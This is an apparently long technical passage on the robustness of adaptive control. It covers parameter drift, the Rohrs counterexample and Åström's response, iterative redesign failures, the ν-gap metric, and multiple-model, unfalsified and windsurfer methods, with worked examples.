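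Boyd and Sastry proved that when the command has too few spectral lines, the estimates approach the set of values for which the loop matches the reference model at the frequencies present, but need not settle at any point in that set. Hovd and Bitmead simulated a case with five unknown parameters and a command made of two sine waves, which has one line fewer than needed. The estimates drifted throughout a run of two million samples, which would last 23 days at one sample per second. Apart from a poor start, the loop followed its command well and the estimates wandered by less than 2 per cent, so drift does not always lead to a burst within a practical time.

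Counting frequencies is not enough when there are disturbances. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a result that guarantees bounded signals if the level of excitation is large enough relative to the disturbance. The model must also have the right form. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives an example with one unknown parameter, so a constant set point provides enough excitation, but the plant has a constant offset that the model omits. The parameter estimate compensates for the offset, so the output is correct but the estimate is wrong. With a set point of 1 and the settings in the example, this resting state is stable at an offset of 0.9 but becomes unstable at about 0.95. Above that, the loop bursts repeatedly, even without noise.

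### Good control removes the information

Persistent excitation requires the signals to keep varying, but a regulator is designed to hold the output steady. The better the controller performs, the less information its measurements contain about the plant. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes this for the linear quadratic regulator, a standard design that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. Running a nearly optimal controller does not provide enough information to identify the parameters needed to compute the optimal one.

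The obvious remedy is to add a probing signal to the input. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) points out that constant probing worsens tracking and increases control effort, and serves no purpose once the estimates have converged. A weaker probe harms tracking less and needs less control effort, but learning takes longer. Because the inequality squares the signals, halving the probe's amplitude quarters the information it supplies in a given time. The paper proposes letting the amplitude fade as the estimates improve. It must fade no faster than the estimates converge, or they will never converge. Learning is also slower than with constant probing.

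Feldbaum coined the term dual control for the problem of choosing an input that both regulates a plant and provides information about it, which is also the problem of exploration in reinforcement learning. Computing the best such controller is intractable in general. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, found an explicit solution for linear plants with a single input, where the input's effect is unknown but the rest of the dynamics are known. The controller adds a random term to the input until it has enough data, then becomes deterministic and uses its estimates as if they were true.

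Many designs work without excitation because good tracking does not require correct parameters. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes this as a notable achievement of adaptive control. But when disturbances are present, the parameters can drift because the loop lacks the information that excitation would provide. Sethares, Lawrence and colleagues (1986), in *Parameter drift in LMS adaptive filters*, showed that the parameters of a common adaptive filter can grow slowly without limit while every other signal stays bounded or even decays to zero. This can happen without rounding errors or an excessive adaptation gain.

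An engineer could also let learning fade. Hovd and Bitmead explain that a least-squares estimator that gives equal weight to all past data eventually stops adapting, so it can't follow even slow changes in the plant. Discounting old data restores this ability but also allows drift when excitation is poor.

### Freezing adaptation on a vibrating beam

Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, tested a more direct approach, which is to stop learning once control is good enough. They clamped one end of an aluminium beam, half a metre long and a millimetre thick, in a bench vise. A shaker near the clamp vibrated the beam at 20 hertz, and they used a second shaker near the middle to try to cancel the motion at the tip, which they measured with a laser. Because the second shaker and the measurement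 point were in different places, the response had extra phase lag.

The controller worked in steps of five milliseconds. Its output to the beam was a weighted sum of its last 15 outputs and the last 15 measurements. The 30 coefficients in this sum were adjustable and all started at zero. The adaptive law, called retrospective cost adaptive control, estimates at each step how large the past vibration would have been with different coefficients. It then chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squares of these estimates, plus penalties on control effort and on departure from the starting values. The designer has to supply the sign of the beam's response, its delay in steps and, for this kind of disturbance, the frequency to cancel, but doesn't need a full model of the beam.

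A single sine wave has two spectral lines, so by the count used for model reference control, it would determine about two combinations of the 30 coefficients and leave the others free to drift. As the controller reduces the vibration, measurement noise also makes up more of the measured signal.

The stopping rule uses a running root mean square (RMS) of the tip's displacement z, in millimetres. At each step k the controller updates the mean square m:

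m_k = λ·m_(k−1) + (1 − λ)·z_(k−1)², with λ = n/(n + 1).

The number n sets how many recent samples count towards the running average m. If the square root of m is at least 0.05 millimetres, the coefficients adapt. If it is lower, the coefficients and the matrix that sets the adaptation gain stay fixed. Averaging delays this freeze until the vibration has stayed small for a while. A rule based on the instantaneous displacement would keep switching learning off and on, because a vibration passes through zero twice in every cycle. If a vibration of 1 millimetre RMS stopped at once, learning would continue for about 0.3 seconds with n = 10 and about 15 seconds with n = 500.

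Paredes Salazar and Goel first simulated a beam, using n = 500 and choosing light damping and noisy measurements to encourage drift. Without the stopping rule, the controller suppressed the vibration, but its coefficients kept changing and its performance later got worse. With the rule, the coefficients froze and the vibration stayed small.

The real beam behaved the same way with n = 10, or one cycle of the disturbance. When learning continued after the vibration had subsided, the coefficients drifted and suppression became worse. Paredes Salazar and Goel report that in the worst case the loop became unstable. When the rule switched learning off, the coefficients stayed bounded and the vibration stayed suppressed. They plot displacement, input and coefficients for the comparison but give no figure for the reduction in vibration, and they have not proved that the rule keeps the loop bounded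 in general. Unlike the usual repairs (leakage, dead zones and projection), the rule leaves the adaptive law unchanged while learning is on.

### When the plant changes after the freeze

A frozen controller has constant coefficients, so it cannot compensate for a loose bolt, an added mass or a weakening shaker. But it still checks the RMS at every step and resumes learning when the RMS reaches the threshold again. A sudden vibration of 1 millimetre would restart learning within a few samples, even with n = 500.

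Smaller changes can go uncorrected. If the vibration settles at 0.04 millimetres when the controller could have achieved 0.01, learning never resumes. A change may also reduce the stability margin without affecting the present vibration. Tsakalis noted that with any estimator, the plant's parameters can move during quiet periods in directions that produce no prediction error, and the error appears only when the signals change. If the frozen loop has become unstable by then, its vibration has to grow past the threshold before the controller starts to correct it.

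Relearning may be slow as well. The retrospective cost weights all its data equally, so measurements from before the change would still influence the coefficients. Paredes Salazar and Goel kept the beam and the disturbance the same within each run, so their experiments do not show how quickly the controller would recover.

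## What happens when the real system has dynamics or disturbances the model leaves out?

Every real plant has disturbances and some fast dynamics that its model leaves out, but the stability proofs of the late 1970s assumed that neither was present. Rohrs's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (1982), examined how the main families of adaptive controller behave when both are present. It concluded that the controllers would very likely become unstable, so nobody could use any of them with confidence. Rohrs and three co-authors published several versions of the argument up to 1985, and engineers call its simulated example the Rohrs counterexample.

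### The plant and the controller

The plant in the example is

y = 2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229) · u.

The designer knows only the first factor, which has a time constant of one second. The second factor could represent an actuator. It has a steady gain of 1 and poles at −15 ± 2i, so its transients decay fifteen times faster than the first factor's. Designers would normally leave it out of the model.

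The reference model is 3/(s + 3), so the designer wants the plant to respond three times faster than it does alone. The controller is u = kr·r + ky·y, where r is the command. With e as the plant's output minus the model's, the adaptive laws are

dkr/dt = −e·r and dky/dt = −e·y,

with both adaptation gains equal to 1. If the plant really were 2/(s + 1), the gains kr = 1.5 and ky = −1 would match the model exactly. Rohrs and colleagues started every run from kr = 1.14 and ky = −0.65.

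With constant gains, the poles of the full loop are the solutions of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458ky = 0.

They are stable as long as ky lies between about −17 and 0.5. A fixed controller with the starting gains would therefore have a very large stability margin.

### Why the adaptive law has infinite gain

An adaptive law of this kind multiplies the error by a measured signal w and integrates the product to get a parameter. The controller then multiplies that parameter by w again. Apart from its sign, the resulting contribution to the control input is

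v(t) = w(t) · ∫ w(τ)·e(τ) dτ, integrated from 0 to t.

Suppose w = c·sin(ωt) and the error is e = a·sin(ωt + φ). The product w·e averages ½·a·c·cos φ, so its integral grows in proportion to time. Multiplying that integral by w gives the response, a sine wave at the original frequency whose amplitude grows as ½·a·c²·cos φ·t even though the error's amplitude is constant.

The gain of such an operation is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size, where a signal's size is the square root of the integral of its square. With c = 1 and φ = 0, the ratio after T seconds is about 0.29·T, which grows without limit, so the gain is infinite. Rohrs and colleagues proved this for the example's adaptive law and reported that all the other algorithms they studied also had infinite gain.

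Infinite gain alone does not make a loop unstable. The integrator in an ordinary industrial controller also has infinite gain, but only for constant signals, where this plant has no phase lag. The adaptive law has infinite gain at any frequency that w and e share.

The adaptive law's gain has no upper limit, but the classical proofs can still establish stability because the law is also passive. The integral of its input e times its output v is never negative, since it equals half the square of the integral of w·e. A feedback loop that joins a passive element to a strictly positive real one is stable whatever the gain. The dynamics left out of the model add lag, and the rest of the loop is then no longer positive real. Stability now depends on the gain, so the proofs no longer guarantee it.

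### Positive feedback at 16.1 radians per second

Phase lag is one cause of instability. At s = iω, the imaginary part of the polynomial above is ω·(259 − ω²), which vanishes at ω = 16.1 radians per second. At this frequency the loop lags by exactly 180° for every constant ky in the stable range, so a correction from the adaptive law arrives half a cycle late and adds to the error.

At first this does little harm, because the loop passes only about 6 per cent of a signal at 16.1 radians per second. But once the growing gain of the adaptive law reaches about 16 at that frequency, the product of the two gains exceeds 1 and the oscillation reinforces itself. Rohrs and colleagues called this reasoning heuristic, because engineers can't treat each frequency separately in a nonlinear loop, and they tested it by simulation.

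The first command was r = 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t). The oscillation in the output and the two gains grew steadily, and within 20 seconds the loop became violently unstable. At that moment both gains were still well inside the range that is stable for a fixed controller, so checking the current gains would have given no warning.

With r = 0.3 + 2·sin(8t), no instability appeared in 20 seconds. At the starting gains, the lag at 8 radians per second is 133°, less than 180° but more than the 90° that the proofs allow.

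An oscillating disturbance can also make the loop unstable. In another run with a constant command of 2, a disturbance of 0.5·sin(16.1t) entered the measured output, and the loop went unstable within the 72 seconds plotted.

### Drift worked by hand

The other route needs no particular frequency. It needs only an error that the controller cannot remove, and the scalar loop from the start of this report shows it with little algebra. Add a constant disturbance d to the plant:

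dy/dt = a·y + u + d, with u = −k·y and dk/dt = γ·y².

Once k exceeds a, the output settles close to d/(k − a). A higher gain makes this smaller but never zero, so the gain keeps rising:

dk/dt = γ·d²/(k − a)².

If k starts close to a, the solution is

(k − a)³ = 3·γ·d²·t.

In a plant that matched its model, this drift would continue for ever and do no harm. Now suppose that the real loop contains two neglected lags of 0.1 seconds each, perhaps an actuator and a sensor. For constant k its poles satisfy

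(s − a)·(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0,

and with a = 1 the loop is stable only for k between 1 and 16.2. The table takes a = γ = d = 1.

| Time (s) | Gain k | Error y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 15.4 | 0.07 |
| 1,170 | 16.2 | 0.07, and the loop is about to oscillate |

The error shrinks for nearly twenty minutes. After that, the oscillation increases y², which raises k faster. This law can never lower k, so the loop cannot recover the way it does after a burst.

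The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. With d = 0.1 the loop lasts a hundred times as long, about 33 hours, and with d = 0.01 it lasts about four and a half months. In the earlier example of a sensor with a constant offset of 0.1, a is 3, so the offset has the same effect on the gain as a disturbance of 0.3. Adding the same two lags to that example would make the loop unstable once k passes 9.8. The gain, which drifted harmlessly for a hundred days without the lags, would reach this limit in about twenty minutes.

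### The drift in the simulations

With a constant command, Rohrs and colleagues found this drift at every disturbance frequency they tried. When they changed the disturbance from 0.5·sin(16.1t) to 0.5·sin(8t), the output appeared to settle into a small steady oscillation, but ky drifted until the loop became unstable within the 560-second run.

They also tried a command of zero with a constant disturbance of 3 on the output, which is the ordinary task of holding a plant at rest. In their 1,120-second plot, the output settles for a long time with a steady error, but this loop also eventually becomes unstable. By the same hand calculation, the measured output settles at 3/(1 − 2ky), so ky falls at a rate of 9/(1 − 2ky)² and reaches the limit of −17 after about 800 seconds.

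The constant disturbance had to be larger than the sine waves to cause failure in a comparable time, because the loop suppresses constant errors better than fast ones. Only the part of the disturbance that remains in the output drives the drift, and the time to failure varies inversely with the square of that part.

A further run replaced the neglected factor with 100/(s² + 8s + 100), which is slower and less damped. This moves the limit on ky from −17 to about −4.4. A disturbance of 0.1·sin(8t), a fifth of the earlier amplitude, destabilised this loop in about the same time as before, because ky drifted more slowly but had less far to go to reach the limit.

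### An error in the first version

In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) reported simulations in which disturbances of a few millionths, including a constant disturbance of 0.000003, caused instability, and they remarked on how small these were. Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic then found errors in the simulations, which Rohrs and colleagues acknowledged and corrected in 1983. The constant disturbance in the corrected run was a million times larger.

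That correction matters for the practical argument. Rohrs and colleagues maintained that any persistent disturbance, however small, destabilises the loop, and the formula gives the same result. But by the same inverse-square rule, a constant disturbance of three millionths would take about 25 million years to do so. Disturbances of a hundredth or a tenth of the signal could do it within the months that industrial controllers run.

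The 1985 article also softened the conclusion. In 1983 the authors wrote that existing adaptive algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods, and that infinite gain "will cause" instability when there are unmodelled dynamics. They also listed a third cause of instability, any command frequency at which the plant cannot match the model. The 1985 article dropped this third cause and changed "will cause" to "can cause". It applied its negative conclusion only to the algorithms as published, and accepted their use where a backup controller known to be stable, or another safeguard, could guarantee stability.

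### Åström's explanation

The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström directly after the article by Rohrs and colleagues. Åström did not dispute the simulations, and thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment". But Åström thought that infinite gain was not the whole problem, and that the trouble came from the choice of command. A year earlier, in *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984), Åström had traced such behaviour to disturbances interacting with unmodelled dynamics, with persistent excitation playing a major role.

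As in the bursting example, a constant command leaves the two adjustable parameters free to drift along a line. Here the output equals the command whenever 2kr/(1 − 2ky) = 1, that is, when

kr = 0.5 − ky.

The starting gains lie almost exactly on this line, which crosses the stability limit at ky = −17 and kr = 17.5.

A sine wave determines two parameters, and Åström argued that a sufficiently slow and strong one would remove the difficulty. The example allows a check. For a command at a single frequency ω, exactly one pair of gains makes the full plant match the reference model:

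kr = 3·(259 − ω²)/458 and ky = (229 − 31ω²)/458 − kr.

| Command frequency (rad/s) | ky | kr | Loop with these gains held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | 1.7 | stable |
| 8 | −5.1 | 1.3 | stable |
| 12 | −10.0 | 0.75 | stable |
| 16.1 | −17.0 | 0 | at the limit |
| 20 | −25.7 | −0.92 | unstable |

This explains the puzzling run at 8 radians per second. The lag was 133° at the starting gains, but at the matching gains the loop has the same lag as the reference model, only 69°. The adaptive law could settle at gains that keep the loop stable, though the constant 0.3 in the command shifts them slightly. At 16.1 radians per second, the only matching gains put the loop exactly at its stability limit, and at higher frequencies they make it unstable.

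Åström conceded that a designer may not be free to choose the command. In that case, the controller can monitor the excitation and, when it is poor, either add a perturbation or stop adapting. Åström summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data" and noted that several practical systems already worked this way.

Rohrs and colleagues accepted part of this in the same article, but pointed out that the inputs in their unstable runs included sine waves that counted as exciting by the usual measure. The excitation must therefore be strong enough at low frequencies to outweigh any high-frequency signals. They also warned that even a well-excited loop may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error.

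### Was positive realness necessary?

Reviewing the dispute twenty years later, Anderson described the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive algorithms. Anderson replied, among other things, that positive realness was sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a loop that loses it may still be stable.

Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, showed exactly how much of the condition a slow adaptive law needs. Let H be the transfer function from parameter errors to output error, and let the signal that multiplies a single unknown parameter have power p₁, p₂ and so on at frequencies ω₁, ω₂ and so on. For slow enough adaptation the loop is stable if

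p₁·Re H(iω₁) + p₂·Re H(iω₂) + … > 0,

and unstable if the sum is negative. Re H is the real part of H, which is negative when the lag is between 90° and 270°. With several parameters, the same test applies to the eigenvalues of a matrix of such sums. Positive realness would require every term to be positive, whatever the signal, and not just the sum.

The result supports Anderson's reply but also confirms part of the original complaint. If the sum is negative, the parameters drift away even when the signals are persistently exciting, and slower adaptation only delays the drift, as with the MIT rule. The criterion is also local. It assumes that the loop would be stable with constant parameters and that the parameters start near their resting values, so it does not restore the classical proofs' guarantee, which held for any starting point.

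Åström's 1989 survey *Adaptive Control* applies this kind of averaging to a single unknown gain, whose correct value is 1. The model is 1/(s + 1), which omits the plant's other factor, 16/(s + 16). The survey compares the MIT rule, which multiplies the error by the model's output, with the later rule based on positive realness, which multiplies it by the command, as in the equation for kr above.

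| Command frequency (rad/s) | MIT rule settles at | Positive-real rule settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 1.059 | 21.5 |
| 4.1 | 1.066 | nowhere (unstable) |

The plant's lag passes 90° at 4 radians per second. The reason for preferring the positive-real rule to the MIT rule was that, if the model were exact, it would be stable at any adaptation gain and the MIT rule would not. With one small omission from the model, the positive-real rule works for far fewer commands. Just below 4 radians per second it is still stable, but its answer is wrong by a factor of more than 20.

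### Commands, disturbances and working controllers

Anderson also objected that some runs lacked excitation and that others excited frequencies the designer's model could not represent. Both objections apply to the example. A constant command excites the plant too little, and no designer who trusted the model only up to a few radians per second would deliberately command the plant at 16.1 radians per second.

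The objection is much weaker for disturbances, because a designer can keep fast sine waves out of the command but cannot control what reaches the sensors. Rohrs and colleagues gave the 60-hertz hum of electrical mains as an everyday example. They also rejected low-pass filtering, because a filter on the plant's output left the problem unchanged and one on the error only lowered the dangerous frequency. Kokotovic and colleagues were more hopeful and showed that suitable filters can improve stability if the designer knows roughly at which frequencies the lag exceeds 90°.

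Anderson also pointed to applications that worked. Åström's survey roughly estimates that more than 100,000 industrial loops used adaptation or automatic tuning by 1989. Some systems had run for over ten years, and more than 4,000 dialysis machines used an adaptive controller. These numbers rule out the strongest reading of the 1982 conclusion, that instability is likely in any practical use.

The estimate is weaker evidence about continuous adaptation because it includes automatic tuning, which can set a controller's gains once and then leave them fixed. According to the survey, tuning is often enough, and designers of special-purpose systems, such as ship autopilots, know a great deal about the plant in advance, which makes safety networks easy to build. Rohrs and colleagues were prepared to accept adaptive control with a safety network in 1985.

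The two sides soon collaborated on *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985), which suggested that so many applications had succeeded because most of them sampled the plant slowly. A controller that takes one reading every half second cannot represent an oscillation faster than 6.3 radians per second. If the model is good up to that frequency and a filter removes faster signals before sampling, the dynamics missing from the model have little effect on the adaptive law.

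Slow sampling is only possible when the control task doesn't require a fast response. A chemical process that takes an hour to respond can easily be sampled slowly. In the Rohrs example, the designer wants a time constant of a third of a second, so sampling every half second would be too slow.

### What survived the dispute

The narrower finding about the unmodified laws held up, but the claim that no adaptive controller deserves confidence did not. Ioannou and Kokotovic reached a similar result by analysis in *Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control* (1984). With unmodelled dynamics, an adaptive regulator is no longer guaranteed to be stable from every starting point. Its output still goes to zero from starting points within a region whose size depends on the neglected dynamics. When the controller has to follow a changing command, those dynamics can even make the signals unbounded.

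*Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control*, from the same year, found five kinds of instability in simple examples, including parameter drift, high-frequency instability and instability caused by adapting too fast. Its modified controller avoided all five under stated conditions, but again only within a limited, though large, region.

Removing the restriction on starting points took much longer. In 2011, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues still called robustness to unmodelled dynamics a long-standing problem in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*. By confining the adaptive parameters to a bounded set, they solved it for linear plants that have constant parameters and a full state the controller can measure.

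Iterative learning control, a neighbouring field, improves a machine that repeats the same task, such as a robot arm on a production line, by correcting its input after each repetition. Inspired by the Rohrs example, Altın and Barton showed in 2018 that an adaptive version of this method also lacks robustness to unmodelled dynamics. Many such methods use the same Lyapunov functions and positive real transfer functions as the controllers of the 1970s.

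## Why can a new controller fail when the model fits all the data?

Several of the failures so far came from parameters that moved while the loop was running. An engineer can avoid this by keeping the controller fixed during each recording and changing it only between recordings. This is called iterative identification and redesign:

1. Run the plant under the present controller and record its input and output.
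2. Fit a model to the recording.
3. Design a better controller for that model.
4. Install the new controller and start again.

Each controller is constant while it runs, so ordinary stability analysis applies. Yet the loop can become unstable at step 4, even if the model fitted every recording. The review *Challenges of adaptive control* lists this failure alongside bursting, the Rohrs counterexample and the failures of the MIT rule. Anderson explains that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, and the new controller may lie outside it.

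### A model that is good at gain 1 and bad at gain 100

Anderson's example has two plants, 1/(s + 1) and 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)). Here the first is the designer's model and the second is the real plant, which has an extra lag of 0.1 seconds. The controller sets the input to u = K·(r − y), where r is the command and y is the output. The table compares the two plants' responses to a step in the command, or in the input when there is no feedback.

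| Gain K | Model | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | rises to 1 with a time constant of 1 s | never more than 0.08 from the model |
| 1 | rises to 0.5 with a time constant of 0.5 s | never more than 0.07 from the model |
| 100 | rises to 0.99 with a time constant of 0.01 s | overshoots by 58 per cent and oscillates five times a second |

With a little measurement noise, the first two rows would give the designer no reason to doubt the model. The closed loops of plant P and model P̂ differ at each frequency by

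K·(P − P̂) / ((1 + K·P)·(1 + K·P̂)).

At 31 radians per second, P and P̂ differ by only 0.03. With a gain of 1, this difference is multiplied by about 1 and is barely noticeable, but with a gain of 100 it is multiplied by about 86, because 1 + K·P is then close to zero.

The second plant is still stable at every gain, but one more lag of 0.01 seconds changes that. The poles of the loop are then the solutions of

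0.001s³ + 0.111s² + 1.11s + 1 + K = 0.

The Routh test determines stability from the coefficients alone. A cubic with positive coefficients has all its roots in the stable region only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here the condition is 0.111 × 1.11 > 0.001 × (1 + K), or K < 122.2. The first-order model predicts stability at every gain, so a designer who wanted a faster response might well choose K = 150. The real loop would then oscillate about six times a second, with the amplitude doubling every 0.7 seconds.

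More data from the same experiment would help only slowly. With a gain of 1, the loop passes less than 1 per cent of the command to the output at 33 radians per second, the frequency where the instability begins. Sensor noise could easily hide such a small signal. The present controller largely determines which frequencies the recording covers, and the next controller may depend on other frequencies. Policies trained by reinforcement learning face a similar problem in situations their training data doesn't cover.

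### A distance between plants under feedback

Comparing step responses is a poor way to judge whether two plants will behave alike under feedback. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a page from an open-source software project, shows this with three plants. The plants 100/(s + 1) and 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²) have nearly the same step response, but with a feedback gain of 1 the first is stable and the second is unstable. The step response of 100/(s − 1) grows without limit, yet under the same feedback this plant behaves almost exactly like 100/(s + 1).

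The ν-gap, or Vinnicombe metric, measures the difference that matters under feedback. At each frequency, the responses of two single-input plants are complex numbers P₁ and P₂, and their distance is

|P₁ − P₂| / (√(1 + |P₁|²)·√(1 + |P₂|²)).

The ν-gap is the largest such distance over all frequencies. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 if the plants fail a further condition based on a count of unstable poles. The denominator gives less weight to differences at frequencies where both plants have high gain, because feedback corrects for them there. For the JuliaControl plants, the ν-gap is 0.89 for the pair with similar step responses and 0.02 for the pair that behaves alike in the loop.

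Each combination of plant and controller also has a stability margin b on the same scale. If a controller stabilises the model with margin b, it stabilises every plant whose ν-gap from the model is less than b. Anderson, Brinsmead and colleagues (2000) add a condition for performance in *Multiple Model Adaptive Control, Part 1*. If the ν-gap is less than a third of b, the closed loop's response changes by at most half its original peak gain.

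The ν-gap between Anderson's two plants is 0.085. For the first-order model, the margin is 1/√(1 + K²), which is 0.71 at a gain of 1 and 0.01 at a gain of 100. The model is accurate enough for the first controller because 0.71 exceeds the gap, but the rule does not guarantee stability with the second.

The rule is conservative because it compares the largest distance, which occurs near 4 radians per second, with the smallest margin, which occurs at very high frequencies. With the third lag included, the ν-gap is 0.094, so the rule guarantees stability only for gains up to about 10, although the loop is stable up to 122. Anderson and colleagues point out that a designer may instead compare distance and margin separately at each frequency, which in this example guarantees stability for gains up to about 120.

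Either version requires a bound on the distance to the true plant, which is not known exactly. *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (2026) studies how to estimate this distance from measurements. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) treats the plant as random and bounds the probability that its distance exceeds the margin. In one example, the expected distance is 0.30 and the margin is 0.71. The accuracy of such a bound depends on the assumed distribution of plants.

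### Switching among prepared controllers

In multiple-model adaptive control, the engineer prepares a set of models before operation, each with its own controller, and a program called the supervisor chooses which controller to use. Hespanha, Liberzon and colleagues, in *Multiple model adaptive control, part 2*, describe a supervisor that predicts the plant's output with every model at once. It adds up each model's squared prediction errors, giving less weight to old ones, and connects the controller for the model with the smallest total. To prevent constant switching, it changes controller only when the current model's total exceeds the smallest by a set percentage, a rule called hysteresis.

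The set of controllers must contain a suitable one for every plant that might occur. Anderson and colleagues proved that a finite set is enough if the unknown parameters have a limited range and the plant varies continuously with them in the ν-gap. They checked a set of 21 controllers for an unstable plant whose gain could be anything from 1 to 40. Earlier researchers had chosen these controllers by trial and error, spacing them 20 per cent apart in gain. The simple ν-gap rule failed for ten of the controllers, but the comparison at each frequency certified all 21.

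Even with a good set of models, the supervisor can choose a bad one. Suppose the set includes the model 1/(s + 1) with a prepared gain of 150, and the real plant is the one with three lags. While a gain of 1 is in use, that model may well have the smallest prediction error. The supervisor then switches to the gain of 150, which destabilises the plant, and switches away only after the growing oscillation has made another model fit better.

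Hespanha and colleagues exclude such pairings by requiring each controller to stabilise all the plants near its model, including their unmodelled dynamics. The designer must therefore know roughly how large those dynamics are. They prove that switching stops after a finite time and the output goes to zero if the plant exactly matches one of a finite set of models and there is no noise or disturbance. The supervisor may still connect destabilising controllers before switching stops.

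### Judging controllers without a model

Unfalsified control is meant to avoid the problem by evaluating the controllers directly. For each candidate C, the supervisor calculates the command that would have produced the recorded u and y if C had been in the loop. If the control law is u = C·(r − y), this fictitious command is y + u/C. The supervisor then gives each candidate a cost based on how large the control input and tracking error were compared with the fictitious command. A candidate with a high cost is rejected as "falsified".

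In *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems*, Wang, Paul and colleagues concluded that closing such an adaptive loop "can never induce instability" if at least one candidate can stabilise the plant. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon tested the method in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control* (2007) on the plant 1/(s − 1), with two candidate gains, 2 and 0.5. Only the gain of 2 stabilises this plant. They started with that gain and the command sin(t), and allowed a switch every five seconds. At the first opportunity, the algorithm switched from the stabilising gain to 0.5.

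In the steady oscillation under the gain of 2, the calculated cost is about 5 for the good controller and 2 for the bad one. The bad controller's cost is lower because its fictitious command is more than three times as large as the real one, which makes its control input and tracking error small in comparison. Its cost rises sharply only after the supervisor connects it.

When the plant started at rest, the bad controller stayed connected for 5 seconds and the control input reached about 4. With an initial state of 10, the controller stayed connected for 20 seconds and the input passed 7,000. With an initial state of 120, it stayed connected for 35 seconds and the input passed 1.2 million. Letting the algorithm switch more often increased the number of switches but didn't reliably reduce the total time under the bad controller. From rest, the total was 7 seconds when the algorithm could switch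 every second and 2.5 seconds when it could switch every tenth of a second.

Dehghani and colleagues do not regard this as a counterexample to the theorem, because the algorithm eventually settled on the good controller and every signal stayed finite. They add that perhaps no algorithm that assumes nothing about the plant can do better. Like the classical theorems, this one does not limit the size of the transient. In a real machine, the actuator would have hit its limit long before the input reached 1.2 million.

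### Rejecting a candidate from recorded data

A better test based on the fictitious command can reject the bad controller before it is connected. Lanzon, Lecchini and colleagues (2006), in *Checking if controllers are stabilizing using closed-loop data*, assume a linear plant that does not change over time and that a known controller already stabilises. Their quickest test applies a constant command and waits for the loop to settle. For a single-input plant and constant positive gains, the candidate controller fails the test if its fictitious command has the opposite sign to the real one.

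The gain of 0.5 fails this test. With the gain of 2, a command of 1 brings the plant to y = 2 and u = −2. With the gain of 0.5, the command would have had to be 2 − 2/0.5 = −2 to produce the same signals.

Passing is not enough, because the test looks only at zero frequency. In the three-lag example, a gain of 150 passes it. Lanzon and colleagues therefore give a full test, which for constant gains K₀ (present) and K₁ (candidate) uses the ratio

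T = (1 + K₁·P)/(1 + K₀·P).

The engineer can measure T from the recorded signals without knowing P. The zeros of T are the poles the new loop would have. If these poles are all stable, the phase of T returns to its starting value as the frequency rises from zero to infinity. Each pair of unstable poles lowers the final phase by 360°.

In practice, the engineer can stop measuring at the frequency above which |T − 1| stays below 1, because the phase of T can't make another turn after that. A smaller change to the controller therefore needs less data. In the three-lag example, starting from a gain of 1, testing a gain of 10 requires measurements up to about 7.5 radians per second, while testing a gain of 150 requires them up to 37 radians per second, where only about 1/150 of the command reaches the output.

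To know where to stop, the engineer needs a rough idea of the loop's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it can follow. Noise also weakens the guarantee. *Data-driven controller validation* proposes another such test, which guarantees stability only for an infinitely long recording. With a finite, noisy recording, the test has to allow for error, so it rejects some controllers that would have worked.

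### Widening the bandwidth in small steps

The windsurfer approach, which Anderson and Kosut introduced in 1991, limits the size of each change to the controller. It begins with a slow controller and widens the bandwidth gradually, fitting a new model whenever the old one no longer predicts the loop well. *A new approach to adaptive robust control*, by Lee, Anderson and colleagues, starts from a stable plant and a controller that already stabilises it with some margin.

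In *The Windsurfer Approach to Iterative Control and Identification Using an H∞ Algorithm*, Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson (2004) increase the bandwidth by 10 per cent at a time. After each increase they check that the design meets its specification on the model and that the real loop behaves much as the model predicts. If either check fails, they discard the latest controller and identify the plant again. They stop when a new model no longer allows an increase.

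They simulated a flexible robot arm with a resonance at 3 radians per second. Starting from a bandwidth of 0.1 radians per second, they used the first model until the bandwidth reached 1.0, the second until 8.2 and the third until 11.2, where the procedure stopped. Going from 0.1 to 11.2 takes about 50 increases of 10 per cent each. An earlier version of the method had reached 12, but the largest difference between its real and predicted closed loops was 2.15, compared with 0.26 for the new version.

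A 10 per cent step can still make the loop unstable, as raising the gain from 115 to 126 would in the three-lag example. The method relies on the engineer noticing beforehand that the real loop oscillates far more than the model predicts.

Anderson and Gevers, in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, propose limiting controller changes by the ν-gap instead, since it also measures the distance between two controllers. If the present controller stabilises the real plant with margin b, any controller less than b away from it will also stabilise the plant. Applying this limit requires an estimate of the real loop's margin but no model of the plant. For the three-lag plant, the largest certified changes are as follows.

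| Present gain | Next gain must be below about |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 |
| 17 | 37 |
| 37 | 56 |
| 56 | 72 |
| 72 | 85 |

The steps shrink as the margin shrinks, and no sequence of them can pass 122. Each step requires a new measurement of the margin, and an error in that measurement could make the next step unsafe.

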